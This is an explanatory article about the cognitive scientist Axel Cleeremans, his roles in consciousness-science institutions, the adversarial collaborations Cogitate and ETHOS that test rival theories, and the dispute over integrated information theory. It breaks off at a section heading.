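# Axel Cleeremans and the testing of consciousness theories: institutions, adversarial collaborations and the dispute over integrated information theory

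## Who is Axel Cleeremans, and what has he done in the institutions of consciousness science?

Axel Cleeremans, born in Brussels in 1962, is a Belgian cognitive scientist who studies how the brain learns and processes information with and without consciousness. He is a research director of Belgium's National Fund for Scientific Research and a professor at the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB), where he leads the Consciousness, Cognition and Computation Group. His field, consciousness science, brings together psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers who want to explain why only some of what a brain does comes with experience. They have proposed many theories but have not agreed on one. Cleeremans has his own, called SOMA, and co-directs ETHOS, a project that tests it against the theories most similar to it. He has also signed two public statements against a rival theory, integrated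 information theory. Since 1999 he has held a series of posts in the field's institutions.

Cleeremans came to study consciousness through his work on learning. His *Vita* (2019) lists a first degree at ULB in 1986 and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991. His doctoral supervisor was James McClelland, one of the psychologists who brought neural networks into the study of the mind. His thesis was about implicit learning, in which people learn regularities that they cannot put into words. In a typical experiment, people press a key each time a light comes on. The lights follow a hidden sequence, and people get faster with practice, though many cannot say what the sequence is. Cleeremans built neural network models of this process, and MIT Press published his book on them in 1993.

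From there he moved towards a claim about consciousness itself, which he named the Radical Plasticity Thesis. The profile *Axel Cleeremans*, from ULB's Center for Research in Cognition & Neurosciences, summarises it as the idea that the brain continuously learns about its own internal states, and that some of those states become conscious because of this learning. The European Research Council funded a project under that name with €2.3 million.

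### Two senses of consciousness and four theories

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) informally describe the first as what consciousness feels like and the second as what it does. (Liad Mudrik is a neuroscientist at Tel Aviv University, and Anil Seth is a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex.) Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to be in a mental state. The paper's examples include the bitter sweetness of a Negroni and the anxiety that a to-do list brings on. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reporting, reasoning and guiding action. Researchers have mostly studied access, because reports and decisions are far easier to measure than feelings. The theories disagree about whether there can be feeling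 without access, among other things.

In Mudrik, Boly and colleagues (2025), *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, the neuroscientist Victor Lamme describes what happens in the brain when a red apple appears briefly on a screen. For about the first tenth of a second, signals sweep forward through the visual areas, which extract features such as colour and orientation. Higher visual areas then begin sending signals back to lower ones. Later still, if the person attends to the apple, activity spreads through much of the brain.

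Lamme's own recurrent processing theory (RPT) places experience at the middle stage. It holds that feedback loops within the sensory areas are enough for conscious perception, and that the later, wider activity is needed only for thinking about the apple or reporting it. Critics find the theory too narrow because it concentrates on vision and does not explain how the brain combines information from different senses.

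According to global workspace theory (GWT), which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in a 1988 book, a person is not yet conscious of the apple at that point. They become conscious of it when information about it is broadcast to many specialised processes, including memory, evaluation and speech. Stanislas Dehaene and others developed this into a neural theory, global neuronal workspace theory, in which the broadcast begins with a sudden "ignition" of activity across a network that includes parietal and prefrontal cortex. Its proponents have trouble specifying how widely information must be broadcast, and to which processes, for something to count as a workspace.

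Higher-order theories (HOTs), which descend from the work of the philosopher David Rosenthal, hold that a mental state is conscious only if another state of the same system represents or monitors it. A representation of the apple could therefore guide a hand to the fruit and still be unconscious. The monitoring state need not itself be conscious. Cleeremans holds a higher-order view and adds that the brain has to learn to represent its own states. He and his co-authors concede that higher-order theorists have not fully specified how one brain state "points" at another. The theories also explain less about the difference between being awake and being in a coma than about what a waking person is conscious of.

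Giulio Tononi and colleagues have developed integrated information theory (IIT) since the 1990s. Its proponents start with properties they take to be true of every experience, such as unity and specificity, and then ask what a physical system must be like to have them. They conclude that consciousness is the system's integrated cause-effect structure, regardless of what the system computes. A quantity called phi (Φ) measures how far that structure cannot be reduced to the structure of its parts. Researchers can calculate Φ only for very simple systems, and critics deny that the starting properties are self-evident.

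### The Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness

The people behind these theories mostly belong to one small scholarly community, whose main society is the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC). According to the ASSC's *About Us* page, the society dates from 1994 and held its first conference in Claremont, California, in 1997. It has met every year since, and the meetings now rotate between Europe, the Americas and Asia. It has an official journal, *Neuroscience of Consciousness*, and awards the William James Prize each year to an early-career researcher. The board nominates one candidate for president each year, and the voting members approve the choice.

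Cleeremans joined the board in 1999 and was the main organiser of the society's fourth meeting, held in Brussels from 29 June to 2 July 2000. Its subject was the unity of consciousness, the fact that a person sees, hears and feels one scene rather than separate signals. The ASSC's *Scientific Program* (2000) lists speakers from many camps. Baars and Tononi led a workshop with the philosopher John Bickle on criteria for consciousness in the brain, and Rosenthal led another on the philosophy of mind. Tononi gave a plenary talk called "Consciousness integrated and differentiated", and the next morning the neurobiologist Semir Zeki gave one called "The Disunity of Consciousness". Cleeremans gave himself only a small role in the program, as discussant in a symposium on implicit and explicit cognition, and also looked after the web page.

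Cleeremans edited the resulting book, *The Unity of Consciousness*, which Oxford University Press published in 2003. The chapters on the publisher's contents list closely match the talks, including one titled "Consciousness differentiated and integrated". The book also contains *What is the Unity of Consciousness?* by Bayne and Chalmers (2003). Its first author, the philosopher Tim Bayne, later edited a much larger book with Cleeremans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Unity of Consciousness* describes the 2003 book as "an excellent collection".

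Cleeremans also did less visible work on ASSC committees. The society's *Past Leadership* page, the older of its two public records, lists him on the benefits and publicity committee in 2004–2005, the student committee from 2005 to 2008 and the prize committee from 2008 to 2012. In his CV, he adds that he chaired the prize committee from 2009, with Tononi, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neuroscientist Chris Frith as members, and that he helped choose the programme for five later ASSC meetings.

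The records disagree slightly on the dates of his larger posts. The older record has two conflicting entries for his time on the board, one for 1999–2009 and "2011-" with no end date, the other for 2012–2018. Cleeremans's CV gives 1999–2009 and 2012–2018, which is probably right. For the presidency, the older record has "Election postponement due to COVID" against 2020 and Cleeremans's name against 2021. The ASSC's current list has his name against both years and the note about the postponement against 2021. In his CV, dated December 2019, before the pandemic, Cleeremans already described himself as elected president for 2020–2021 (though on a later page he wrote only "2020"), so the postponed election can hardly have been his own. Most likely, he took office in 2020 and stayed on through 2021 because the society put off choosing a successor.

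Cleeremans is no longer on the board. His only current post in the society's listing is a seat on the eleven-member prize committee. Kia Nobre of Yale University is president for 2026, and Adrian Owen of the University of Western Ontario follows in 2027. The field is small, and the same people keep appearing as prize-winners, judges, collaborators and opponents. Stephen Fleming of University College London, for example, directs ETHOS with Cleeremans and has just joined the board. In a statement published with the ASSC's *Election Results*, he mentions winning the William James Prize in 2012, the last year of Cleeremans's first term on the prize committee.

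The list of past presidents shows this best. At least seven of them have put forward or developed one of the theories described above:

| Year | President | Theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | Bernard Baars | Global workspace theory |
| 2005 | Stanislas Dehaene | Global neuronal workspace theory |
| 2008 | David Rosenthal | Higher-order thought theory |
| 2009 | Giulio Tononi | Integrated information theory |
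| 2012 | Victor Lamme | Recurrent processing theory |
| 2020–2021 | Axel Cleeremans | SOMA, a higher-order theory |
| 2023 | Joseph LeDoux | A higher-order theory |

Block, who distinguished phenomenal from access consciousness, was also president, in 2003. Tononi is a past president too, and held the office more than a decade before Cleeremans, which is relevant to how much weight the title adds to Cleeremans's criticism of IIT. The presidency is good evidence that colleagues respect a person's work and trust them to run things, but it is not an endorsement of the person's theory, since the members have at different times approved people whose theories cannot all be true.

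### The Oxford Companion to Consciousness

Cleeremans's other large piece of service was co-editing *The Oxford Companion to Consciousness*, a single-volume reference book of nearly 700 pages (Bayne, Cleeremans and Wilken, 2009). Bayne was then teaching philosophy of mind at Oxford. Patrick Wilken, a member of the ASSC's first executive board, was a neuroscience editor at the publisher Cell Press. With Cleeremans as the psychologist, the three covered the main disciplines, though how they divided the editing is not documented.

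The publisher of *The Oxford Companion to Consciousness* describes it as the product of five years of work, with over 250 entries. Gary Bartlett, a philosopher at Central Washington University, counted 244 in his review, running from "access consciousness" to "zombies" and averaging around 2,000 words. He classed 69 as primarily philosophical and another 18 or so as partly philosophical, which leaves just under two-thirds as straightforward science. The editors intended this balance, writing in their preface that a full understanding of consciousness would come, if at all, "only with the methods of science". They chose the topics with the help of an analysis of ten years of ASSC meeting reports, so what the society's members discussed in the late 1990s and early 2000s helped determine the book's contents.

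The editors gave competing theories separate entries, and often asked a theory's inventor to write its entry. Zeki, for example, wrote on "microconsciousness", the theory that led him to speak in Brussels about disunity. Ten topics, including pain, dreaming and the self, each have a philosophical entry and a scientific one. Bayne wrote 12 entries, including a philosophical one on orgasm, which some philosophers use as a counterexample to a theory of what gives experiences their character.

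Bartlett thought the result the most comprehensive book of its kind and recommended it to every researcher in the field and every university library. He especially praised the entries on animal consciousness and the mixing of disciplines within single articles. His most serious complaint was about partisanship. It is natural for a theory's inventor to explain it, but some contributors also promoted their own theories in entries that were supposed to survey a whole area. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn and two collaborators covered the long dispute over whether mental images are picture-like by defending Kosslyn's side, and never mentioned Zenon Pylyshyn, its best-known opponent. Rosenthal built the general entry on philosophy and the study of consciousness around a defence of higher-order thought theory. Readers could find a second view of imagery in its paired entry, but Rosenthal's entry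 was not among the ten pairs, so a newcomer who started there would have seen all the other theories framed by a contested one.

The remaining complaints are smaller. The book has no index, and its cross-references are haphazard. A reader who looks up "smell", for example, finds nothing because the entry is under "olfaction". The entry on iconic memory is missing a figure, and typographical errors appear every few pages. Bartlett also found most entries too dense for anyone new to cognitive science, although the publisher promised the book would be accessible to the general reader.

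The *Companion* also included an entry titled *Machine consciousness*, by Owen Holland, a roboticist at the University of Sussex, in 2009, long before chatbots drew public attention to the subject. Cleeremans edited the entry but did not write it, so it does not show his own opinion.

### What such posts can influence

These posts gave Cleeremans a say in who spoke at meetings, which young researchers won a prize and what a standard reference work covered. He could influence which ideas got a hearing, but not which were true. The society's own attempt to bring the theorists closer together illustrates this limit.

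In 2022, the year after Cleeremans's presidency, the ASSC's meeting included a public debate between advocates of four theories. Dehaene spoke for the global neuronal workspace, Lamme for recurrent processing, Fleming for the higher-order theories and the neurologist Melanie Boly for IIT. The organisers asked each speaker what their theory explains, by what mechanism, and which results might change their mind. Mudrik and colleagues, who wrote up the event, concluded that there was more controversy than agreement, even about what consciousness is and how to recognise a conscious state.

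Lamme counts it as experience when a person's visual cortex has formed a full image of an apple, feedback loops included, even if the person is attending to something else and could not report it. He expected a workspace theorist to call this state preconscious and a higher-order theorist to call it unconscious. All three could accept the same brain recordings and still disagree, because they start from different criteria for what counts as conscious. Lamme said the dispute becomes "almost a matter of taste".

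## Why does Cleeremans want rival theories tested against each other?

Lamme's remark about taste describes a field in which theorists can keep their positions whatever the brain recordings show. Cleeremans thinks this is partly because researchers mostly run experiments that their preferred theory is likely to pass. He makes this argument in *Theory as adversarial collaboration* (2022), a commentary he wrote alone.

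Cleeremans's argument starts from confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists should instead try to prove their theories false. Cleeremans thinks scientists are as prone to the bias as everyone else, and that journals make it worse by preferring positive results to null ones. Consciousness researchers also have a personal reason to avoid risky tests. When a theorist's standing depends on how well supported the theory is, it takes courage to design an experiment that could refute it, and vague predictions make such experiments easy to avoid. Cleeremans's remedy is adversarial collaboration, in which rivals design the experiment together.

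### The ConTraSt database

The commentary accompanied a survey of the field's experiments, Itay Yaron and colleagues' *The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies of consciousness theories* (2022). Yaron, a doctoral student of Mudrik's, and his colleagues searched nearly 7,000 records. They kept 365 papers from 2001 to 2019, reporting 412 experiments, whose authors had interpreted their findings in light of GWT, IIT, RPT or the HOTs. GWT came up in 224 of the experiments and the HOTs in only 12.

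Most of the studies mentioned a single theory. Only 15% of the experiments challenged a theory, about 35% set out to test a theory's prediction, and 7% tested more than one. In the rest, researchers brought in a theory afterwards to explain their results, or mentioned one only in passing. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth cite these percentages in *Consciousness science* as a sign of what holds the field back. By then the database had grown to 511 experiments, and they still saw the same tendency to look for confirmation.

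Yaron and colleagues also trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases, to predict from an experiment's methods alone which theory its findings would support. It was right about 80% of the time. Guessing from how often each theory won support would have been right about 68% of the time, so the methods clearly helped, but less than the 80% figure suggests. One of the best predictors was whether a study compared overall states, such as waking and anaesthesia, or particular contents, such as seeing a face and missing it. Of the experiments supporting IIT, 79% studied states, while 73% of those supporting workspace theory studied contents.

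Cleeremans thought the classifier's success could mean that researchers are biased, but also that the theories target different aspects of consciousness. Workspace researchers tend to show people words and numbers, for example, while supporters of recurrent processing tend to use simple striped patches. He sees this as a reason for more contact between the camps, because a mature theory should explain all of the data.

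Either way, the pattern weakens the evidence for every theory. A successful prediction is weaker evidence for a theory if the same result would have been likely even if the theory were false. Suppose a laboratory chooses an experiment that has a 90% chance of supporting its theory if the theory is true and an 80% chance if it is false. A success then multiplies the odds on the theory by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If the second figure were 30%, the same success would triple the odds. These numbers are invented, but two of the survey's findings suggest that much of the literature is closer to the first case. Experiments designed to test a prediction challenged theories more often than experiments that were linked to a theory only afterwards. Also, when the team combined the brain areas reported in all the imaging studies, they covered most of the cortex, but sorting the studies by the theory they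 supported produced four different maps, each matching its own theory.

Researchers generally regard the four theories as incompatible. If so, at least three of them are wrong, even though some of the wrong ones have long lists of supporting results. IIT and workspace theory could both be right if IIT is about states of consciousness and workspace theory is about its contents, but then neither would be the general theory of consciousness that its proponents want.

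### Kahneman's method

Adversarial collaboration comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he traced it to a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree in advance that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The result would come out as he expected, and within minutes she would explain why it fitted her view. When she designed a test of his theory, he too explained why the result fitted his view.

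Before an experiment, theorists provisionally concede that a result their theory does not seem to allow would count against it, because the extra assumption needed to explain that result is hard to find. Once they know the result, they can work backwards to the assumption much more easily, and they do so quite sincerely. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit".

In the protocol Kahneman later developed, the rivals commit to precise predictions, and an arbiter they both trust keeps the records. They also accept beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose a follow-up. Kahneman thought the main gain came at the design stage, because researchers tend to choose experiments that will favour them, without quite noticing, while an opponent pushes for ones likely to prove them wrong.

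He did not expect the participants to change their minds. The benefit is for onlookers, who can see whether a theory's proponents respond to unfavorable results by improving the theory or by making excuses. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, a private funder, was by then spending $20 million on five such projects about consciousness. The theorists had signed a commitment to take contrary results seriously, but Kahneman predicted that they would break it.

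### What Cogitate did and found

Cogitate, the first of the five, grew out of a workshop in Seattle in March 2018. According to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023), the 14 participants included Dehaene, Tononi and Hakwan Lau, a higher-order theorist. They could not find predictions that distinguished higher-order theories from workspace theory clearly enough, so Cogitate tested only IIT and global neuronal workspace theory.

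*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported results from 256 participants. The researchers recorded 120 with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which locates brain activity well but is slow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which is fast but locates activity less precisely. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who had electrodes inside their skulls. These electrodes give good timing and location but cover only parts of the brain.

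Everyone did the same task, watching a series of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each on screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and facing left, right or forwards. Before each block they learned two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object, and had to respond only to those. This let the researchers examine how the brain responded to a letter that the person saw clearly but had no reason to think about or report. The researchers had registered the predictions in advance, along with what would count as passing or failing. For fMRI and MEG, they worked out their analysis methods on a third of the data and tested the predictions on the rest.

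| Question | IIT | Global neuronal workspace theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where does the brain hold information about the picture? | Predicted: the back of the cortex, with nothing added by the front. Held, though the theorists did not consider it a critical test. | Predicted: the prefrontal cortex has it too. Held for category (face or object); mostly failed for orientation. |
| What happens while the picture stays on screen? | Predicted: activity at the back lasts as long as the picture. Held for category; failed for orientation. | Predicted: a burst in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appears and another when it goes. Only the first appeared. |
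| Which areas synchronise? | Predicted: lasting synchrony among areas at the back. Failed. | Predicted: brief synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects. Failed on the registered measure; held on an exploratory one. |

The missing second burst is the worst result for workspace theory. When a picture vanishes, the person becomes conscious of a blank screen, so the workspace should update. Yet none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes in the main analysis showed the predicted pattern. The method could detect this pattern, since it did so at ten electrodes in visual areas. The prefrontal cortex also carried no detectable information about which particular face or object the person was looking at, though the person was conscious of it.

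For IIT, the most serious failure is the lack of lasting synchrony, because the theory ties consciousness to how a network's parts affect one another. This evidence is a little weaker because only 12 of the implanted electrodes were in the early visual areas that the test required, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The evidence for IIT's success on duration is also weaker than the table suggests, as only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex tracked how long the picture stayed on.

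The team announced the findings on 23 June 2023 at the ASSC's meeting in New York, on a giant chart with successes in green and failures in red. IIT had slightly more green. The project's leaders insisted that nobody had won, but some press coverage treated the event as a contest between two theories. A letter against IIT, which Cleeremans signed, followed within months. Onstage that evening, the neuroscientist Christof Koch also conceded a 25-year-old bet with the philosopher David Chalmers that science would by then have found the neural basis of consciousness.

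Kahneman's forecast came true almost at once. Boly, defending IIT, suggested that the missing synchrony "may be due to sampling limitations". Dehaene suspected that people's minds had wandered, so their experience no longer followed the picture. Either could be right, and the shortage of electrodes in early visual areas gives Boly's explanation some support, but neither researcher had offered their excuse when agreeing to the test.

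In the paper, which *Nature* published on 30 April 2025, the consortium declined to judge the theories and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) concludes more bluntly that neither central prediction held up fully, and that the more important lesson is how limited current brain measurements are.

### Did the experiments miss the point?

Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth conceded in *Consciousness science* that the experiments "did not directly test the core aspects of either theory". But they considered the experiments meaningful tests of what the theories predict about the brain, and hoped that the failures would lead theorists to correct themselves. Mudrik was one of Cogitate's three leaders, so she was partly judging her own project.

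Ferrante and colleagues had acknowledged the problem. Each theory has an abstract core (integrated information, or a global workspace) and a separate claim about where in the brain to find it. Current methods can test the claim about location much more easily than the core. A theorist whose prediction fails can therefore give up the claim about location and keep the core.

The defence is still a good one, because the same limitation applies to the theories' successes. Much of the support in the ConTraSt database also concerns where and when brain activity occurs, such as activity at the front for workspace theory and at the back for IIT. If those results count in a theory's favour, its failed predictions in Cogitate have to count against it. A theorist could consistently dismiss both, but would then have much less evidence for the theory.

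The results give much less support to Cleeremans's larger hope of eliminating theories. In the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How ETHOS* (2025), he described the foundation's programme as an attempt at "reducing the number of contenders by actually proving them wrong". Cogitate took seven years from the first workshop to publication and eliminated neither contender. Olivia Carter, a psychologist and former president of the ASSC, told Quanta Magazine that the theories were too different to compare, because IIT is concerned with what people experience and workspace theory more with memory and attention.

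If Carter is right, rival theorists may have to agree on what they are measuring before they can eliminate any theory. Amerio, Coucke and Cleeremans (2024) argued that adversarial collaboration, together with mathematical modelling, can help rival researchers agree on definitions and measures. Cogitate was better at this more modest task than at eliminating theories, because it made the theorists commit to predictions they had never spelled out before.

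In Cogitate's first experiment, people saw every picture clearly, so the researchers never compared conscious with unconscious perception. This makes the failed predictions more convincing as evidence against the theories, because nobody can blame the failures on a faint stimulus. The successful predictions are weaker evidence, since finding information about a face in activity at the back of the brain does not show that this activity makes the person conscious of the face.

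A second Cogitate experiment addresses this. Participants play a game resembling Tetris while faces and objects flash up, and the game sometimes stops so they can say whether they noticed one. In 2023 the team expected results in 2024, but it was still analysing them in 2025, according to the University of Birmingham's *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test* (2025).

The 2026 publications from these projects are mostly plans and data. *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception* (Khalaf, Richter and colleagues, 2026) provides scans of 118 Cogitate participants for others to analyse. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes how another team will test the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

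INTREPID, a collaboration that tests IIT against two other theories, is the most promising answer to the complaint about cores. IIT ties experience to the connections among neurons, so it implies that these connections can shape experience even where the neurons are silent. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) describes an experiment that tests this by looking for distortions of perceived space around the blind spot, where the eye has no receptors. A theory that explains experience by neural activity gives no obvious reason to expect such distortions. The team will combine its results using a Bayesian scheme chosen in advance, which should leave less room for arguing afterwards about how much each result matters.

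### ETHOS and Cleeremans's own theory

Cleeremans's own theory is on trial in ETHOS, which compares four higher-order theories. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's grant record, *Empirical tests of higher-order theories of consciousness (HOTTEST)*, gives its budget as $3,464,328 and its dates as December 2023 to September 2028. The four theories differ on what it takes for a brain to monitor or represent its own states:

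- **Higher-order representation of a representation (HOROR):** having an experience consists in representing one's own representation in the right way.
- **Perceptual reality monitoring (PRM):** the higher-order process judges whether activity in the senses reflects the outside world or something else, such as imagination.
- **Higher-order state space (HOSS):** Fleming's theory, on which the higher-order state tracks whether there is anything there to perceive at all.
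- **The self-organizing metarepresentational account (SOMA):** Cleeremans's theory, on which the brain has to learn to represent its own states.

SOMA grew out of Cleeremans's work on implicit learning. A person who has got faster at the hidden sequence of lights must already represent something about it. According to SOMA, that representation guides the fingers but is not yet conscious, because the brain does not represent the representation itself. The person becomes conscious of the knowledge only when the brain, as it goes on learning, also learns about its own activity and comes to represent the fact that it holds this knowledge. The "self-organizing" in the name refers to this learning, which needs no teacher and is not itself conscious. On this view, a brain acquires consciousness through experience, and how much it has could vary with what it has learned about itself. The other three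 theories can allow for learning, but do not make it the source of consciousness.

ETHOS concentrates on two disagreements. One is whether higher-order states are rich or sparse, which Fleming explains using the example of an apple. On a sparse theory, the visual system holds all the details, such as red and round, and the higher-order state only marks them as a strong, reliable signal. On a rich theory, the higher-order state also contains the details.

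The other disagreement is over whether a higher-order state can misrepresent what it monitors. Suppose the visual system signals red while the higher-order state represents green. Some theories imply that the person sees green. Others rule this out because, in those theories, the visual system supplies the content of experience.

Cogitate's results already bear on the choice between rich and sparse higher-order theories. Ferrante and colleagues pointed out that the lack of detail in the prefrontal cortex is a problem for any higher-order theory on which that region supplies the content of visual experience. The problem applies to rich theories that place their higher-order states there, but not to sparse theories, which don't require the region to represent those details.

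The foundation's article on ETHOS describes three experiments:

1. Rachel Denison of Boston University and Megan Peters of the University of California, Irvine, lead a study of adaptation, the way that prolonged exposure to something changes how people perceive what comes next. It is meant to separate rich theories from sparse ones.
2. Nadine Dijkstra of University College London (UCL), with Jorge Morales of Northeastern University, uses brain imaging to see how the brain treats perception and imagination. This matters most for the sparse theories, which disagree about whether the higher-order state tells the two apart.
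3. Zoltan Dienes leads a study of misrepresentation that uses hypnotic suggestion. A hypnotised person might report that a red apple looks green, and the question is whether their higher-order state has changed while their visual system still signals red.

The hypnosis experiment looks the hardest to interpret. Someone who says the apple is green may be seeing green, or may be going along with what the experimenter seems to want. *Consciousness science* contains a general warning about this risk. A brain scan could help only if the researchers already knew which activity was the higher-order state, and the theories differ on what to look for. In *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025) examined several much-debated cases of this kind, including higher-order misrepresentation, and concluded that it is hard to move the debate forward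 with any of them.

Fleming and Cleeremans both have theories at stake, so they have stayed out of running the experiments. This rule is useful because it prevents them from, say, dropping an inconvenient participant or trying a second analysis when the first one disappoints. But it cannot prevent bias in the choice of experiment, where Kahneman thought most of the bias enters, because an adversarial collaboration needs the theorists to help make that choice. The other theorists, who want different results, have to guard against that bias. The rule also does not stop anyone from explaining away the results later. Written commitments from the theorists beforehand do more to prevent that than keeping them out of running the experiments.

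The separation is also hard to maintain fully in such a small field. Dijkstra works at the same university as Fleming. In Cogitate, according to ARC-COGITATE's account of the project (2025), Boly was both an official proponent of IIT and the lead investigator at one of the sites that recorded from patients, although other people collected the data. ETHOS has further safeguards that do not depend on this separation. The team will repeat its analyses on data it has set aside, and make its data and procedures freely available so that sceptics can check them.

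ETHOS has apparently not published its main results yet. The team planned to finish designing the experiments by July 2025. ARC ETHOS's news feed reported a first in-person meeting in Brussels that September, along with a conference presentation from the imaging study.

ETHOS cannot show that higher-order theories as a family are right, because it compares them only with one another. If the sparse theories beat the rich ones, Dehaene or Lamme could accept every result and still deny that consciousness needs a higher-order state. The failure of all four theories could weaken the case for the family somewhat, but a win for SOMA would show only that it is the best of the higher-order theories. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Predictions of First-Order and Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2025) describes another of the foundation's collaborations, which addresses the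 wider question. It aims to find out whether sensory representations are enough for visual awareness or higher brain areas have to represent them again. The border between first-order and higher-order theories is itself unclear. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth list PRM as a higher-order theory when they describe ETHOS, but their description of the other project seems to treat it as first-order.

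## Why did Cleeremans sign two statements against integrated information theory?

ETHOS leaves out integrated information theory, but Cleeremans signed a 2023 letter that called the theory pseudoscience and a 2025 journal article that called it unscientific. He does not appear to have published his reasons for signing. Ten other researchers drafted the letter, five others were the article's lead authors, and about a hundred people signed each text, so the arguments in them may not all be his.

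### How the two statements came about

The dispute began in June 2023, on the evening the Cogitate team presented its results in New York. Megan Peters, who leads one of the ETHOS experiments, was in the audience. Snaprud (2024), in *Scientists Portrayed as Mass Murderers*, reports that she disliked hearing the two theories set against each other as if one had to win. She also objected that the team had presented its results to the public and the press before independent researchers could check them. The Economist then wrote that IIT "seemed to have won on points".

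Hakwan Lau, the higher-order theorist who had attended the Seattle workshop, was by then reviewing the Cogitate paper for *Nature*. According to Zimmer (2025), who covered the dispute for the New York Times, Lau complained in July that the team had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. He posted his review online in August and then helped to write an open letter, whose other drafters included Fleming, Peters and Joseph LeDoux.

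IIT-Concerned, Fleming and colleagues posted their letter, *The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness as Pseudoscience*, on the preprint server PsyArXiv in mid-September 2023, with 124 signatures. They argued that journalists had presented IIT as a leading, tested theory although Cogitate had not tested its core ideas, and that the theory has implausible implications, such as conscious logic gates. They also worried that public acceptance of IIT could affect decisions about coma patients, abortion, AI and research on lab-grown brain tissue. They wrote that the pseudoscience label should apply until someone could test the theory "as a whole", but they did not deny that it had intellectual merit.

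The letter caused an uproar, and the group spent over a year turning it into a longer article. Lau told Snaprud that they had voted to keep the word "pseudoscience". The article's title uses the milder word "unscientific". *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the April issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, and Tononi and his colleagues replied in the same issue.

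Seven ASSC presidents signed in 2023: Baars, Dennett, Frith, LeDoux, Cleeremans, the neuroscientist Melvyn Goodale and the psychologist Marisa Carrasco. They signed as individuals, not on behalf of the society, of which Tononi is also a past president. The dispute was not on the programme of the ASSC's 2024 meeting in Tokyo. Baars is not on the 2025 list of signatories, for reasons that are not public. Several signatories, including Cleeremans, have theories that compete with IIT, so the number of names is weak evidence against it. IIT's defenders also have a stake in the dispute, so it is more useful to examine the arguments.

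### What Φ measures

Most of those arguments depend on Φ. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic, Anil Seth and colleagues, 2026) explains how the theory's proponents arrive at it. The current version of IIT lists six basic properties of every experience: it exists, it exists for itself, and it is specific, unified, definite and structured. To look for matching properties in a physical system, a researcher calculates how much information the system's present state carries about its previous and next states, treating all states as equally likely beforehand. The researcher then divides the system into parts and calculates how much of that information is lost.

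Take two units, A and B, each of which is either on or off. At every tick of a clock, each copies the other. Anyone who knows the present state of the pair can predict its next state exactly, which amounts to two bits of information, one per unit. Cutting the wire from A to B makes B's next state a coin toss and loses one bit. Cutting the other wire does the same to A. Every way of dividing the pair loses something, so the pair is integrated. If each unit copied only itself, separating them would lose nothing, and they would count as two systems. (The full formula is more complicated, but it also looks for the division that does the least damage.)

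According to IIT, a group of parts is conscious if it is more integrated in this sense than any other group that overlaps with it. The pattern of causes and effects within the group, called its cause-effect structure, determines what the experience is like. Φ is the sum of the integrated information in that structure and is supposed to measure the amount of consciousness.

Wilson (2023), in the New Scientist article *Theory of consciousness branded 'pseudoscience' by neuroscientists*, reported that the number of possible divisions grows so fast that nobody can calculate Φ in practice for networks of more than about ten units. Brains pose a further problem that a faster computer would not solve. The formula requires the probability of each next state given only the present one, but in a brain that probability usually depends on earlier states too. For example, a neuron that has just fired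 cannot fire again for a moment. If a researcher records only whether each neuron is firing or silent, a recovering neuron looks the same as one that is ready to fire. Barrett and colleagues conclude that Φ is not well defined for brains. IIT also requires a search over every possible way of dividing matter and time into units, and nobody has worked out how to do that search.

### Did Cogitate test the theory?

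The signatories wrote that Cogitate's predictions were "not really logically related to the core ideas of IIT". Proponents of IIT link Φ to the back of the brain through anatomy, because the neurons there are densely connected in a way that ought to produce a lot of integrated information. Since nobody has calculated Φ for any piece of cortex, this link is an educated guess rather than a consequence of the theory. Joel Snyder, one of the article's five lead authors, told Zimmer that other theories could have generated the same predictions. A supporter of recurrent processing theory, for example, would indeed also expect experience to depend on activity in the visual areas.

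The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who did his doctorate with Tononi, replied to the letter line by line in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*. He agreed that the predictions did not test IIT in detail, but pointed out that the same was true of workspace theory. Mudrik, who had co-led the project, defended it in Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, saying that the team had "managed to falsify one of its predictions". The signatories were right that Cogitate gave IIT little support, but it gave workspace theory little support too.

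Their complaint about the press is weaker. Hoel checked the five news articles that the letter cited and found that all of them described the results as mixed or ambiguous. Two used the word "leading", and both applied it to workspace theory as well. One signatory, the philosopher Joshua Shepherd, has since called IIT "a leading theory of consciousness" in his summary of the 2025 article. Lau's grievance was broader. He thinks IIT's advocates have promoted it to journalists for a decade, and that attention from the media and private foundations has counted for more than scientific merit. One of the foundations he has in mind is the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which also funds ETHOS.

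### The inactive grid

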